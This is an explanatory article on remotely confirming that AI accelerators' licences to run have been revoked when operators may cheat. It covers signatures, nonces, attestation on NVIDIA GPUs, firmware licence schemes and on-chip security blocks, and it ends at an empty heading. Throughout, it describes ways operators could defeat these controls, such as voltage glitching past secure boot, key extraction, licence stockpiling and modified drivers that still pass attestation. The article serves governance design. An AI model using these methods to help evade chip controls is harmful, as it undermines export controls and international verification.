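# Confirming from a distance that an AI chip's right to run has been revoked, when its operator may cheat

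## What it means to revoke a chip's right to run, and to check it remotely

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the computation needed to train and run AI models. Several AI governance proposals would let such a chip run only while it holds a permission. A regulator or treaty body could revoke that permission after the chip has been installed in somebody else's building. Checking the revocation remotely means finding out over a network, with no inspector on the premises, whether the chip has stopped running.

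Suppose a regulator has allowed a company abroad to run 10,000 accelerators, and on 1 March it withdraws permission because it believes the company rents them to a customer under sanctions. The regulator is the authority, and the company is the operator. The chips are in the operator's building, its staff administer the servers, and any message to a chip crosses its network. The verifier, a technical office working for the authority, sends a question to every chip. By the next morning it has 9,940 signed replies, each stating that the chip is locked. The 60 chips that have not answered may be broken, unplugged or still running, and the verifier cannot tell which from their silence alone. How much the 9,940 replies prove depends on what information a signed message can contain, and on how much of the machine the operator could alter before the message left the building.

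Interest in the problem grew largely out of export controls, with which the United States and allied countries try to keep adversaries from using advanced accelerators for military purposes and surveillance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described chip smuggling as already under way. It proposed "operating licenses" that would let a manufacturer or regulator shut out an owner who had acquired a chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds two more uses: deterring theft, since a chip that soon stops working is worth less to a thief, and verifying agreements between governments, each of which would want proof that the other is keeping its word. Hardware attracts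 this attention because, unlike data and algorithms, it can be counted. By one estimate the paper cites, high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly meant protecting the user's secrets from outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker.

### Three claims under one word

An official's announcement that 10,000 chips "have been revoked" can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the authority has withdrawn permission for the chips to run, that the chips enforce the withdrawal, or that the chips are doing no work.

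The authority's own records are enough to show that it has withdrawn permission. These can be a signed and dated order listing the 10,000 chips, or a ledger showing that it issued no licence for any of them after 1 March. A reply from the data centre would add nothing to this evidence. If two governments issue licences jointly, each will want to see the other's ledger, but this doesn't involve the operator.

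To confirm that a mechanism inside each chip is enforcing the revocation, the verifier would need to know that the device responding is the chip on the list, that it runs firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) which checks for a licence, and that its stored record shows no valid one. The verifier would also need some reason to believe that the firmware still controls the circuits. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work by Kulp, divide such a mechanism into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. These parts can fail separately. A meter that undercounts extends a licence beyond its term, and a bypassed throttle lets the chip run at full speed without a licence.

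Showing that a chip is doing no work requires evidence about its physical activity over the whole period in question. That evidence could come from its power draw, its heat, or a task that keeps it too busy for anything else. A working lock is not enough, because some designs only slow an unlicensed chip down. Chips can also keep running on licences that have not yet expired. If the operator's last licences run until 20 March, the 10,000 chips can compute for another 19 days, or 190,000 chip-days in total, while every lock works perfectly. Nor does inactivity show that a lock works, since a chip lying in a crate does no work even if its lock is broken.

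### Signatures, nonces and a question to one chip

The replies in the example carry digital signatures, which rely on a pair of related numbers called a private key and a public key. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues for federal agencies, describes the procedure. The signer condenses the message into a short digest with a hash function and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if someone has altered the message. The private key must stay secret, because anyone with a copy can produce valid signatures that are indistinguishable from the owner's. Each accelerator would have its own private key in the silicon, and a registry would hold the matching public keys.

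A signature also stays valid after the chip's state changes. Suppose chip 4,217 signs the message "locked" on 2 March. The operator stores the signed message, finds a way to unlock the chip, and sends the stored copy again on 9 March. This is a replay attack, and according to NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms, signatures do not protect against it. The usual remedy is a nonce, a value that the protocol never repeats with the same key. NIST's definition does not require a nonce to be unpredictable, but a revocation check should. If the verifier numbered its challenges 1, 2, 3, the operator could have a locked chip sign the answers to next year's challenges in an afternoon, then unlock it.

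With an unpredictable nonce, a challenge-response exchange with chip 4,217 goes like this:

1. The verifier draws a random number, notes the time, and sends the number through the operator's network.
2. Driver software on the server hands the number to a security processor inside the chip.
3. The security processor gathers the facts it has to report, such as the firmware version and the state of the licence, adds the random number, and signs the bundle with the chip's private key.
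4. The server returns the signed bundle, together with a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip's public key.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the reported facts with the values it expects.

NVIDIA's GPUs already support this kind of exchange, though for other purposes. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user's post on the company's developer forum, describes the sequence for the Hopper generation of chips. NVIDIA's technical documentation page *GPU Claims* lists the nonce and an overall pass or fail among the fields of the result. Another field gives the reason for a certificate's revocation, which is different from revoking a chip's right to run. Revoking a certificate warns verifiers to stop trusting signatures that depend on it, but does not by itself stop a chip from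 computing.

If everything matches, the verifier has learned that some holder of chip 4,217's private key signed these facts after the verifier chose the number, but not when the facts were gathered. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a device may record values when it starts up and sign them much later, and that its state may change immediately after it signs. A gap of a few seconds hardly matters to a bank deciding whether to accept one transaction. But a revocation is supposed to last, so the verifier has to keep asking, and between questions it depends on the lock.

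### What the chip must remember

Most of the time, no verifier is querying the chip, so its own hardware must enforce the licence. When the chip powers up, secure boot checks the firmware's signature before letting it run, and halts if the check fails. If an operator writes a version without the licence check, the chip will not load it. A related technique records what the chip loads without blocking any of it. Code in read-only memory measures the next program, usually by taking its hash, then starts it. That program does the same for the one after, and so on up to the operating system. The chip can later report this chain of measurements to a verifier.

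Even with secure boot, an operator can present old data to genuine firmware. If the chip's memory records that a licence is unused, the operator can copy the memory, use the licence, and then write the copy back so that the licence appears unused again. This is called rollback. A chip can defend against it with a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only rise and that survives a loss of power. If each licence carries a serial number and the chip rejects any number the counter has already passed, restoring the old memory does not let the operator use the licence again.

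Flash memory can store such a counter's total without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so it cannot record every arithmetic operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the running total at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when the power fails. Without that last save, an operator could erase most of the count by cutting the power just before each hourly save. They also discuss fuses, tiny links on the chip that a current can burn through and that no software can restore. Burning one fuse per increment gives a counter that is very hard to wind back, but the supply of fuses is limited, so the method is practical for counting licences but not operations. A chip that detects tampering could also blow fuses to disable itself.

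The chain of checks has to begin with code and keys that nothing earlier has checked, called the root of trust. NIST's *roots of trust* gives as one of its definitions "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian dictionary of security terms, gives the ISO/IEC definition, under which the component must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. If an operator has corrupted the root of trust in chip 4,217, the chip's signed reply looks exactly like a truthful one.

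### Attestation, and who relies on whom

In attestation, a device reports its identity and condition and signs the report with a key that its hardware protects. The common terms come from RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as an informational document, not a formal internet standard. The attester (in the example, the chip) produces the evidence. The verifier (here, the technical office) appraises the evidence against a policy and reference values, and the relying party (here, the authority) bases a decision on the verdict. The manufacturer is usually an endorser, vouching that chips of this make protect their keys and measure themselves correctly.

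The operator has no role of its own in this scheme, although every message passes through it. The authority cannot always choose its verifier. According to Intel's documentation, its attestation service forwards evidence from NVIDIA GPUs to NVIDIA's verification service and issues no result if that service is unavailable. An authority that used Intel's service for these GPUs would rely on NVIDIA both to vouch for the chip and to check its evidence.

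Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the scheme with devices that need access to something, such as a computer joining a network or a server requesting health records. Whoever controls the network or the records, called the relying party, refuses access until the evidence is satisfactory. By default the relying party does not assume a device is compliant, which is safe because a device that sends no evidence gets no access. Revocation is harder because the operator of a revoked chip already has the chip, the electricity and the model, and may need nothing that the authority could withhold. One of the examples does suggest a way around this. A watchdog timer inside a machine forces a restart unless fresh, satisfactory results keep arriving, so the relying party is inside the device itself. A dead-man's switch on an accelerator would work similarly, with the chip checking the authority's signature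 on each new licence and stopping when none comes.

Aarne (2025), in the short conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, says that attestation can currently show that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. Aarne proposes extending today's piecemeal attestation to a whole data centre and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe attestation on a newer generation of chips as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. The measurement is part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode that keeps code and data safe from the machine's own operating system. In their tests, the mode reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when a well-configured system answered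 users' requests, and by 10 to 13% when eight GPUs trained a model. The slowdown is therefore a weak excuse for leaving the mode off. But a measurement taken at launch does not record how much work the chip does afterwards, and the protected mode, by design, disables the profiling tools that would trace the GPU's activity in detail.

### How much of the machine the operator controls

Discussions of cheating often grade operators by how willing they are to cheat. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same scale. It runs from attackers who spend little and fear discovery to attackers who spend heavily and do not care who notices. Willingness is separate from capability, since a cautious government may own an excellent laboratory and decline to use it on accelerators, while a reckless firm may have only basic tools. It helps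 to sort operators by what they can access, in five levels.

At the lowest level, the operator controls the network and can block, delay, copy or resend any message between the verifier and the chip. Signatures prevent forgery and fresh nonces let the recipient detect old messages, but cryptography cannot make a blocked message arrive. The operator may also have a legitimate reason to block messages. O'Gara and colleagues report that many leading AI developers want to strengthen their security by measures such as cutting systems off from outside networks.

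An operator who controls the host software controls the servers' operating system, drivers and management tools. They can decide which chips the verifier can reach and falsify any unsigned reading. The performance counters in today's chips do not help, because the user can reset them. Signed evidence from a separate security processor can remain reliable even when the host is hostile, if the host cannot access the key.

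An operator who works on the circuit board can reach the power supply, the clock signal, the connectors and any memory outside the chip's package. Briefly disturbing the voltage, known as glitching, can make a processor skip an instruction, perhaps the one that rejects a bad signature. Birkholz and colleagues include glitching among the attacks that call for specialised protective hardware. Boards can also be modified on an industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centres.

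In a laboratory, attackers can open the chip's package, image the circuits with a scanning electron microscope, and alter them with a focused ion beam. Both instruments are getting cheaper. The attackers want the private key, because an ordinary computer with a copy of it can answer every challenge addressed to chip 4,217 while the chip itself keeps computing. If each chip has its own key, they must repeat the extraction 10,000 times, unless the first success exposes a weakness that all the chips share.

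A state with influence over design or manufacture may not need to break anything, because it could have a hidden circuit added or target the keys at the factory. Hidden circuits are getting harder to find as chips grow more complex. Birkholz and colleagues observe that if the manufacturer generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, the keys must exist unencrypted at some point, and anyone who keeps copies can forge the evidence later. If each chip generates its own key, the forger has to get a false public key into the manufacturer's records instead. According to CNAS, the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a handful of allied countries. Few countries therefore have this power, but a rival asked to accept those chips as part of a treaty might not trust the ones that do.

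Sources disagree about whether existing trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Asad and Grunseid, who write for the company Confidential.ai, say that they do, but they assume this protection and measure only its overhead. O'Gara and colleagues write that the physical security of existing TEEs was never meant for untrusted operators working without inspection, and CNAS likewise says that commercial products are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. These two sources are more reliable on this point because they examine adversarial use, which Asad and Grunseid's benchmark does not. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same device on someone else's. Revocation almost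 by definition concerns machines on someone else's premises, and whether possession ultimately defeats the root of trust is one of the main points in dispute.

There are roughly five views on what to do. Some people think it is enough to update the firmware on existing chips so that they need licences, which expire unless the authority renews them. Others would build the lock into new chips and seal the hardware in a casing that responds to tampering. A third group has little trust in keys and would have the verifier test the device's behaviour, for instance by making it fill its memory with data that the verifier can check. A fourth group thinks that only physical observation, by power meters, cameras or inspectors, can confirm that a chip is off. Finally, some critics oppose building remote disabling into chips at all, because whoever controls or steals the switch could use it against legitimate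 owners.

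## The view that expiring licences on existing chips are enough

An order to switch off has to reach the chip, and the operator of a revoked chip has good reason to block it. With expiring licences, the authority never has to send such an order. Each chip runs on a licence that gets used up, and the authority revokes the chip's right to run by issuing no more licences. Blocking the network then hurts only the operator, because it keeps out the new licences the chip needs to keep running. In the example, 60 of the 10,000 chips never answered the verifier. Under a licence scheme, they would stop like the rest when their last licences ran out, whatever the reason they didn't answer, provided that the lock on each chip works.

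Expiring licences also let the verifier do most of its checking before permission ends, while the operator still has a reason to cooperate. The operator needs the next licence, and the authority can withhold it until the chip proves that it runs the right firmware. An operator has nothing to gain by cooperating after a revocation, but the verifier needs no reply on the day permission ends. As long as the operator can't compromise the firmware, this works even if it controls the whole network and every program on the servers.

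In January 2024, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a security module that ties the chip's operation to a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much as software companies do with product keys. The same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed a similar mechanism called "offline licensing". The chip needs no network connection, since the operator can download the licence elsewhere and transfer the file to it. O'Gara and colleagues cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions in Intel's chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on the largest AI training runs.

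Those who proposed expiring licences on existing chips did not claim they would be enough. CNAS treated firmware licences as an early version, an added precaution for exports to places where buyers are likely to divert chips. It wanted tamper-evident and then tamper-proof hardware to follow, and estimated that the hardening work would take 18 months to four years. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) makes the most detailed argument for starting with existing chips. Petrie estimated that a developer could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, with deployment possible within a year. He claimed only a partial solution that might make workarounds "unreliable or very expensive".

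### From the licence to the halt

Petrie's licence is a small file that lists the identity number of one chip, the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and the licence's own serial number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is stored in the chip's firmware, so nobody can replace the key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature on that firmware.

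A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. Kulp and colleagues had considered counting many other things, including arithmetic operations, energy and the volume of data moved to and from memory. Petrie prefers cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track hours of use closely, which gives regulators a simple basis for rules. Cycle counts reveal little about what the chip is computing, but a scheme that only switches chips on or off doesn't require that information.

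Once secure boot has accepted the firmware, the chip goes through four steps:

1. It looks in its non-volatile memory (memory that survives a loss of power) for a licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a serial number larger than any the chip has used before, state a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for example), and bear the regulator's valid signature.
2. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it has none, requests more, and refuses to compute.
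3. If one passes, the chip records its serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. Normal work can then begin.
4. The meter counts down as cycles go by. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The chip marks the licence as used before doing any work, so an operator gains nothing by cutting the power halfway and presenting the licence again. Honest operators also lose whatever remains of a licence when they power the chip down. The chip must accept only serial numbers higher than the last one used. In their summary of the design, O'Gara and colleagues have the chip reject any number lower than the last one used, which, taken literally, would let an operator load the last licence repeatedly.

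Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, a million billion. He gives no clock speed, but at an assumed 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, the sum is:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

If the operator slowed the clock to 1 GHz, the same licence would last 11.6 days, but the chip would do correspondingly less work each day. The licence contains no end date and expires only through use, so a copy that the operator stores unused will work as well next year as it does now. To enforce an end date, the chip would need a clock that the operator could not stop or set back.

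### Evidence before the next licence

Petrie's lock works without attestation because the chip halts whether or not anyone queries it. The authority still needs attestation to confirm that the lock is in place and that the operator isn't hoarding licences.

The simplest way round the lock is to install old firmware. Versions released before the scheme began contain no licence check but carry the manufacturer's genuine signature, so secure boot alone would accept them. The usual defence is rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number that can only rise and refuses any firmware below it. On chips already sold, the operator would have to install the new firmware and then raise the minimum. An operator who only installed the firmware could pass an inspection and then go back to the old version. A signed report therefore has to include the lowest version the chip would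 still accept, as well as the version it is running. Petrie did not know whether existing reports contain this value, and hoped that the manufacturer could add it if they don't.

The ratchet does not protect against a flaw in the current version. If version 12 has a flaw that lets the operator skip the licence check, and the ratchet is set to 12, the operator can keep running version 12 indefinitely. The authority can refuse further licences until the chip attests to a repaired version 13, but an operator exploiting the flaw no longer needs licences. Petrie therefore wants thorough testing before release, outside reviewers, and a programme that pays researchers for reporting bugs.

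An operator can also stockpile licences. Suppose the authority issues chip 4,217 one licence a week and the operator runs the chip only half the time. After a year the operator has about 25 unused licences, enough to run the chip continuously for some 170 days after the authority stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the authority issue more licences only after the chip attests that it has used its earlier ones. The chip would sign the serial number of the last licence it had opened. If the authority never allowed more than one unopened licence at a time, the operator could run the chip for at most 13.6 days after revocation, using the rest of one licence and all of the next.

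None of this requires a live connection. An operator whose chips are cut off from the internet for security can collect their identity numbers and send them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and could send attestation reports the same way. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from the chip manufacturers, who might be reluctant to refuse a customer because of the bad publicity, but would let them distribute approved licences from servers they already run.

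### Asking afresh at every start

The chip has to remember which licences it has used, in memory that the operator cannot roll back. Signing the record would not be enough, because the operator could restore an older signed copy. Petrie would use spare fuses to build a counter that can only go up, like the one in the firmware ratchet, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits.

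If each licence uses one fuse and lasts 6.8 days, 100 fuses would last about 680 days, less than two years, and every restart would use up another licence. For 100 licences to cover a five-year working life, each would have to last at least 18 days. Petrie accepts larger licences as the remedy, but they would also let a chip run for longer after it is revoked.

Petrie offers a variant for chips with no suitable memory to spare. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing fresh random data, which the operator passes to the regulator. If the chip is on the approved list, the regulator signs and returns the request at once, and the chip unlocks for a set number of operations before it must generate another. The random data is a nonce drawn by the chip rather than the verifier, so the chip need not remember past licences. The variant should also prevent most stockpiling, though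 Petrie doesn't claim this, because nobody can get a licence in advance for a nonce the chip hasn't drawn yet.

In return, the regulator's signing service has to be available whenever a data centre restarts, even after a power cut that has also taken down the network. For such interruptions in another design where chips request licences, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests making each licence valid for days and preparing other routes for the nonces and licences, such as satellite links or a courier with a storage device. The variant also still needs some protected memory to store the firmware ratchet, and it depends on good random numbers. If an operator could force the chip to draw the same number twice, the old answer would work again.

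### What NVIDIA's chips can attest today

Petrie's belief that existing chips could support all this rests on a few lines in a product brief for the H100 NVL, an NVIDIA Hopper GPU. According to the brief, a controller called the CEC authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start, and provides rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie reasoned that rollback protection requires secure memory to store the minimum firmware version, and concluded that the H100 has every feature he rates as highly important. He added that it wasn't clear how much room was left in that memory for recording licences.

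Most of the H100's firmware is closed, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studies it by intercepting exchanges between the GPU and NVIDIA's software and comparing them with patents, talks and forum posts. Its account supports Petrie on signed firmware. On boards that have a CEC, a separate controller made by Microchip, the chain of checks starts there and then runs through three processors inside the GPU. Both the CEC and read-only code in the first processor check that processor's firmware. But the brief credits the CEC with the rollback protection on which Petrie's inference depends, and an NVIDIA engineer's description of the chain marks the CEC as "if present". It is unclear whether an H100 without a CEC enforces a minimum version in the same way.

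The chip's identity is more certain. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and that only a security processor on the GPU can read it. When the GPU starts, it derives another key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses that key to sign its reports.

To trust such a report, a verifier has to check a chain of five certificates. The attestation certificate certifies the attestation key and is signed with the device identity key. The device identity certificate certifies that second key, and the chain continues up through a provisioner certificate and a model certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates. The driver supplies the other three, and the operator may have altered the driver, so the verifier discards the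 root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It verifies the signatures up to that root and checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked. It requests the report only after these checks.

The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of acceptable hashes for those versions and compares them with the records. If everything matches, the user may choose to put the GPU into its ready state for confidential work. A licence scheme would have to take that choice away from the user.

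According to NVIDIA's *Compatibility*, the newer Blackwell chips also support attestation with driver release R575 or later. However, Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that, from Blackwell on, a different security processor can start the GPU's control processor. An audit of Hopper's boot chain would therefore not be enough for Blackwell.

NVIDIA's documented results for GPU attestation include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are enabled, and whether the measurements matched. They have no field for a licence number, an amount of use, or the minimum firmware version that Petrie hoped to see.

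The 64 hashed records come closest. A reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* lists fuses among the things that the GPU measures and signs, and an NVIDIA advisory supports this. NVIDIA had repaired some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses to shut off faulty memory channels. This changed the measured values, and with older drivers the repaired chips failed attestation although nothing was wrong with them. A licence counter made of fuses might therefore show up in today's reports, but only as a mismatch, because the verifier can tell from a hash that something has changed, but not what the new value is. A counter of 100 fuses has only 101 possible values, so NVIDIA could publish the hash of each one and the verifier could look up the count, but the counter would need its own record.

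NVIDIA could also report the licence number as a plain value, as it does with version numbers on other chips. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists the records that one of its network chips attests, and several are plain values, including a firmware "security version number". *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* does the same for another NVIDIA chip. Neither document states whether that number is the version now running or the lowest version the chip would accept, and the difference matters here. Still, if NVIDIA can sign a plain version number on these products, doing the same for a licence number on a GPU looks like modest work.

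The harder part is stopping the operator from disabling the licence check. In the forum thread, the user who asked the question had loaded a modified kernel driver, and attestation still passed. The reply confirms that NVIDIA's attestation does not check that driver directly. An operator could therefore remove a licence check from the driver and still pass attestation, so the check has to go into the signed firmware that runs on the GPU.

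NVIDIA built its confidential mode to protect a customer's virtual machine from the company hosting it. Gu and colleagues note that this virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. The operator of a revoked chip may own both the host and the virtual machine, and would then have the access meant for the trusted customer. Outside confidential mode there is little protection, since administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what those registers do. An operator who could reach the licence meter or the halt switch through a register would not need to break any cryptography.

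Two other assessments are cautious on the same points. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) concludes that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident or trustworthy way of monitoring use, which Petrie's meter must provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the H100's protected mode the most relevant one for AI governance, but still classes governance-grade deployment on accelerators as needing research and development. Petrie was right about the signed firmware and probably right about the ratchet. Nobody has publicly confirmed the spare memory, and a trustworthy meter would still have to be built.

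### The attacks Petrie concedes

Petrie says that without changes to the hardware, his design is open to physical attack. An operator might interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals, so Petrie would have the chip take several readings, compare them, and discard the rest of the licence if they disagree. An operator might also find a way to use the chip that avoids the comparison between meter and allowance, so Petrie would tie that comparison to operations the chip must perform often. Revocation ultimately depends on the chip halting, but this is the least developed part of the design. Petrie says only that the defence against an operator who disables the halt will depend on the implementation.

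Anyone who steals the regulator's private signing key can write valid licences for every chip in the scheme. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or perhaps two thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds separate keys for separate batches of chips, and notes that someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. The manufacturer's firmware key seems to me a greater worry than the regulator's key, if only because fewer people control it.

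Anyone who obtains the firmware signing key, by theft or through an employee, can sign firmware that contains no licence check. Requiring more regulators to sign the licences would not prevent this.

Petrie's general reply to the physical attacks is that an operator would have to repeat them across the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. A designer should therefore worry most about cheap attacks that can be repeated on that many. Most operators can't do delicate work on one package after another, which requires expensive equipment and breaks some of the chips.

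This reply is convincing against a thief or a smuggler, because a chip that needs hours in a laboratory before it will run is worth much less on the black market. It is less convincing against a government. If a skilled technician needed four hours per chip, 10,000 chips would take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for twenty people, which a state could easily staff. The reply also covers only attacks that the operator must repeat on each chip. Once a stolen signing key or a firmware flaw has worked on one chip, using it on each further chip takes almost no effort.

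An operator might also extract a chip's own private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists firmware licences on current chips as a possibility, but its discussion of location checks says it is unclear whether those chips protect their keys against physical extraction. Under Petrie's scheme, a stolen key would not unlock anything directly, because the chip checks for the regulator's signature, not its own. But the operator could use the key to forge reports that stored licences had been used, or that a chip's ratchet had been raised when it still admits the old firmware. Petrie would back up the remote checks with unannounced inspections for signs of tampering, so even this view does not rely on remote evidence alone.

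The firmware also has to get onto chips that customers already own. Petrie would prefer a legal duty to update. Failing that, he would make the update a condition of favourable treatment in later export applications, or of keeping the warranty. These conditions work on a company that expects to buy more chips, but hardly at all on a smuggler, who has no warranty and files no applications. The manufacturer can load the firmware and set the ratchet on new chips before they leave the factory, so the scheme would protect future exports better than chips already abroad.

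## The view that the lock must be built into new silicon and sealed hardware

Under a firmware licence, a few checks by one small processor determine whether chip 4,217 runs, and an attacker needs to defeat only one of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common method. The attacker installs altered firmware, then glitches the supply voltage just as secure boot checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the altered firmware can then pass the check and run without ever checking for a licence.

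Petrie, who proposed the firmware scheme in 2024, now describes it as a quick first step that could be vulnerable at single points of failure. His *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* keeps the expiring licence but has thousands of small circuits on the chip check it independently. Another set of proposals, to which he also contributed, leaves the checking to one processor and seals it in a casing with the AI chip. If someone breaks into the casing, it erases the keys and can also destroy the chip. Both approaches need hardware that today's accelerators lack.

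### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie calls the small circuits "security blocks". Each controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. A minimal block could be a switch that reads the first bit of a packet's address and sends the packet left for 0 and right for 1. If the block stops working, the data doesn't arrive and the computation fails.

Each block works as follows:

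1. When the chip powers up, the block sets its usage allowance to zero, so it starts locked.
2. The block draws a 128-bit random number as its nonce. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the operator forwards them to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block uses the authority's public key to check that the licence is genuine and matches the nonce it drew. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
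5. The block subtracts one each time it performs its operation, and stops at zero.

The design allows the operator to control everything outside the block, including the controller that carries the messages, because the block rejects any altered licence. The main design also doesn't need the protected memory that was in doubt on existing chips, because the allowance always starts at zero.

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact published design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of NVIDIA's H100, the sum is:

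40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

This is a share of the chip's transistors, and it equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are packed as densely as the rest of the chip. Petrie acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks could complicate the physical layout.

He also checks whether a nonce might repeat. If a block drew a number that the authority had already signed for any block on any chip, the operator could reuse the old licence. Petrie's footnote puts the number of old licences at 36 × 10¹², but the factors it lists give a tenth of that:

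1,000 blocks × 1 million chips × 2 licences a day × 365 days × 5 years = 3.65 × 10¹²

The printed total would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses for the area. The error is harmless because a new nonce is very unlikely to match an old one. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, so the chance of a match is about 10⁻²⁶ with the corrected total and 10⁻²⁵ with the printed one.

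The number of blocks has more effect on how much data leaves the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks at 16 bytes each, but 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. To renew the licences of 10,000 such chips, the authority would have to sign 100 million nonces. At two renewals a day, that is about 2,300 signatures per second, which ordinary servers can handle. The operator may object more strongly than the authority, because a data centre cut off from outside networks for security would have to let out random numbers, which look just like encrypted data.

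### Nothing on the chip to steal

A block only has to check signatures, so it stores a public key and no private one. The manufacturer wires the public key into the circuit, where nobody can later replace it. An attacker who reads the public key with an electron microscope can't use it to sign a licence. The authority keeps the private key. If someone stole it, the authority couldn't change the matching public key on chips already made.

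If all the blocks shared a secret, an attacker could destroy one chip to read the secret and then unlock all the others without opening them. If the chips hold only a public key, the attacker must alter the circuits of every chip in thousands of places. Petrie would put the security transistors beside the ones that do the block's useful work, so that an attacker's slip would damage the chip. He adds that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for chips made with processes below 7 nanometres.

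Even a small failure rate then becomes costly. Suppose an attacker alters 99.9% of blocks without damaging the chip, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently:

- With 1,000 blocks, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the chips survive.
- With 10,000 blocks, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0045% survive, or about one chip in 22,000.

The main adversary Petrie considers is a well-funded private group with hardware expertise, such as a secret project with a billion dollars, that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips unnoticed. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 each, which would pay for a lot of laboratory work on every chip. Because the cost of that work might not stop the project, the design has to defeat it by ruining most of its chips. Petrie treats a government that attacks the chips openly as a more ambitious case, because it may have been involved in their manufacture or know of secret weaknesses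 in the cryptography.

The survival figures assume that the attacker has to defeat every block. Petrie says this in his introduction, but later writes that disabling a majority would be enough. The number of blocks an attacker must defeat depends on how well the chip works with parts missing. Manufacturers routinely sell processors with faulty units switched off, so an attacker might unlock one region of a chip and leave the rest. Petrie proposes that auditors check that several blocks guard every path through the chip. This would make each region harder to unlock, but unlocking half the chip may still be enough for an attacker.

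Redundancy also doesn't help against a design flaw, because all 10,000 copies would have it. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block on each chip. A single voltage glitch might also affect many blocks at once, so he would randomise the timing of the checks and add detectors that reset the allowance.

### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

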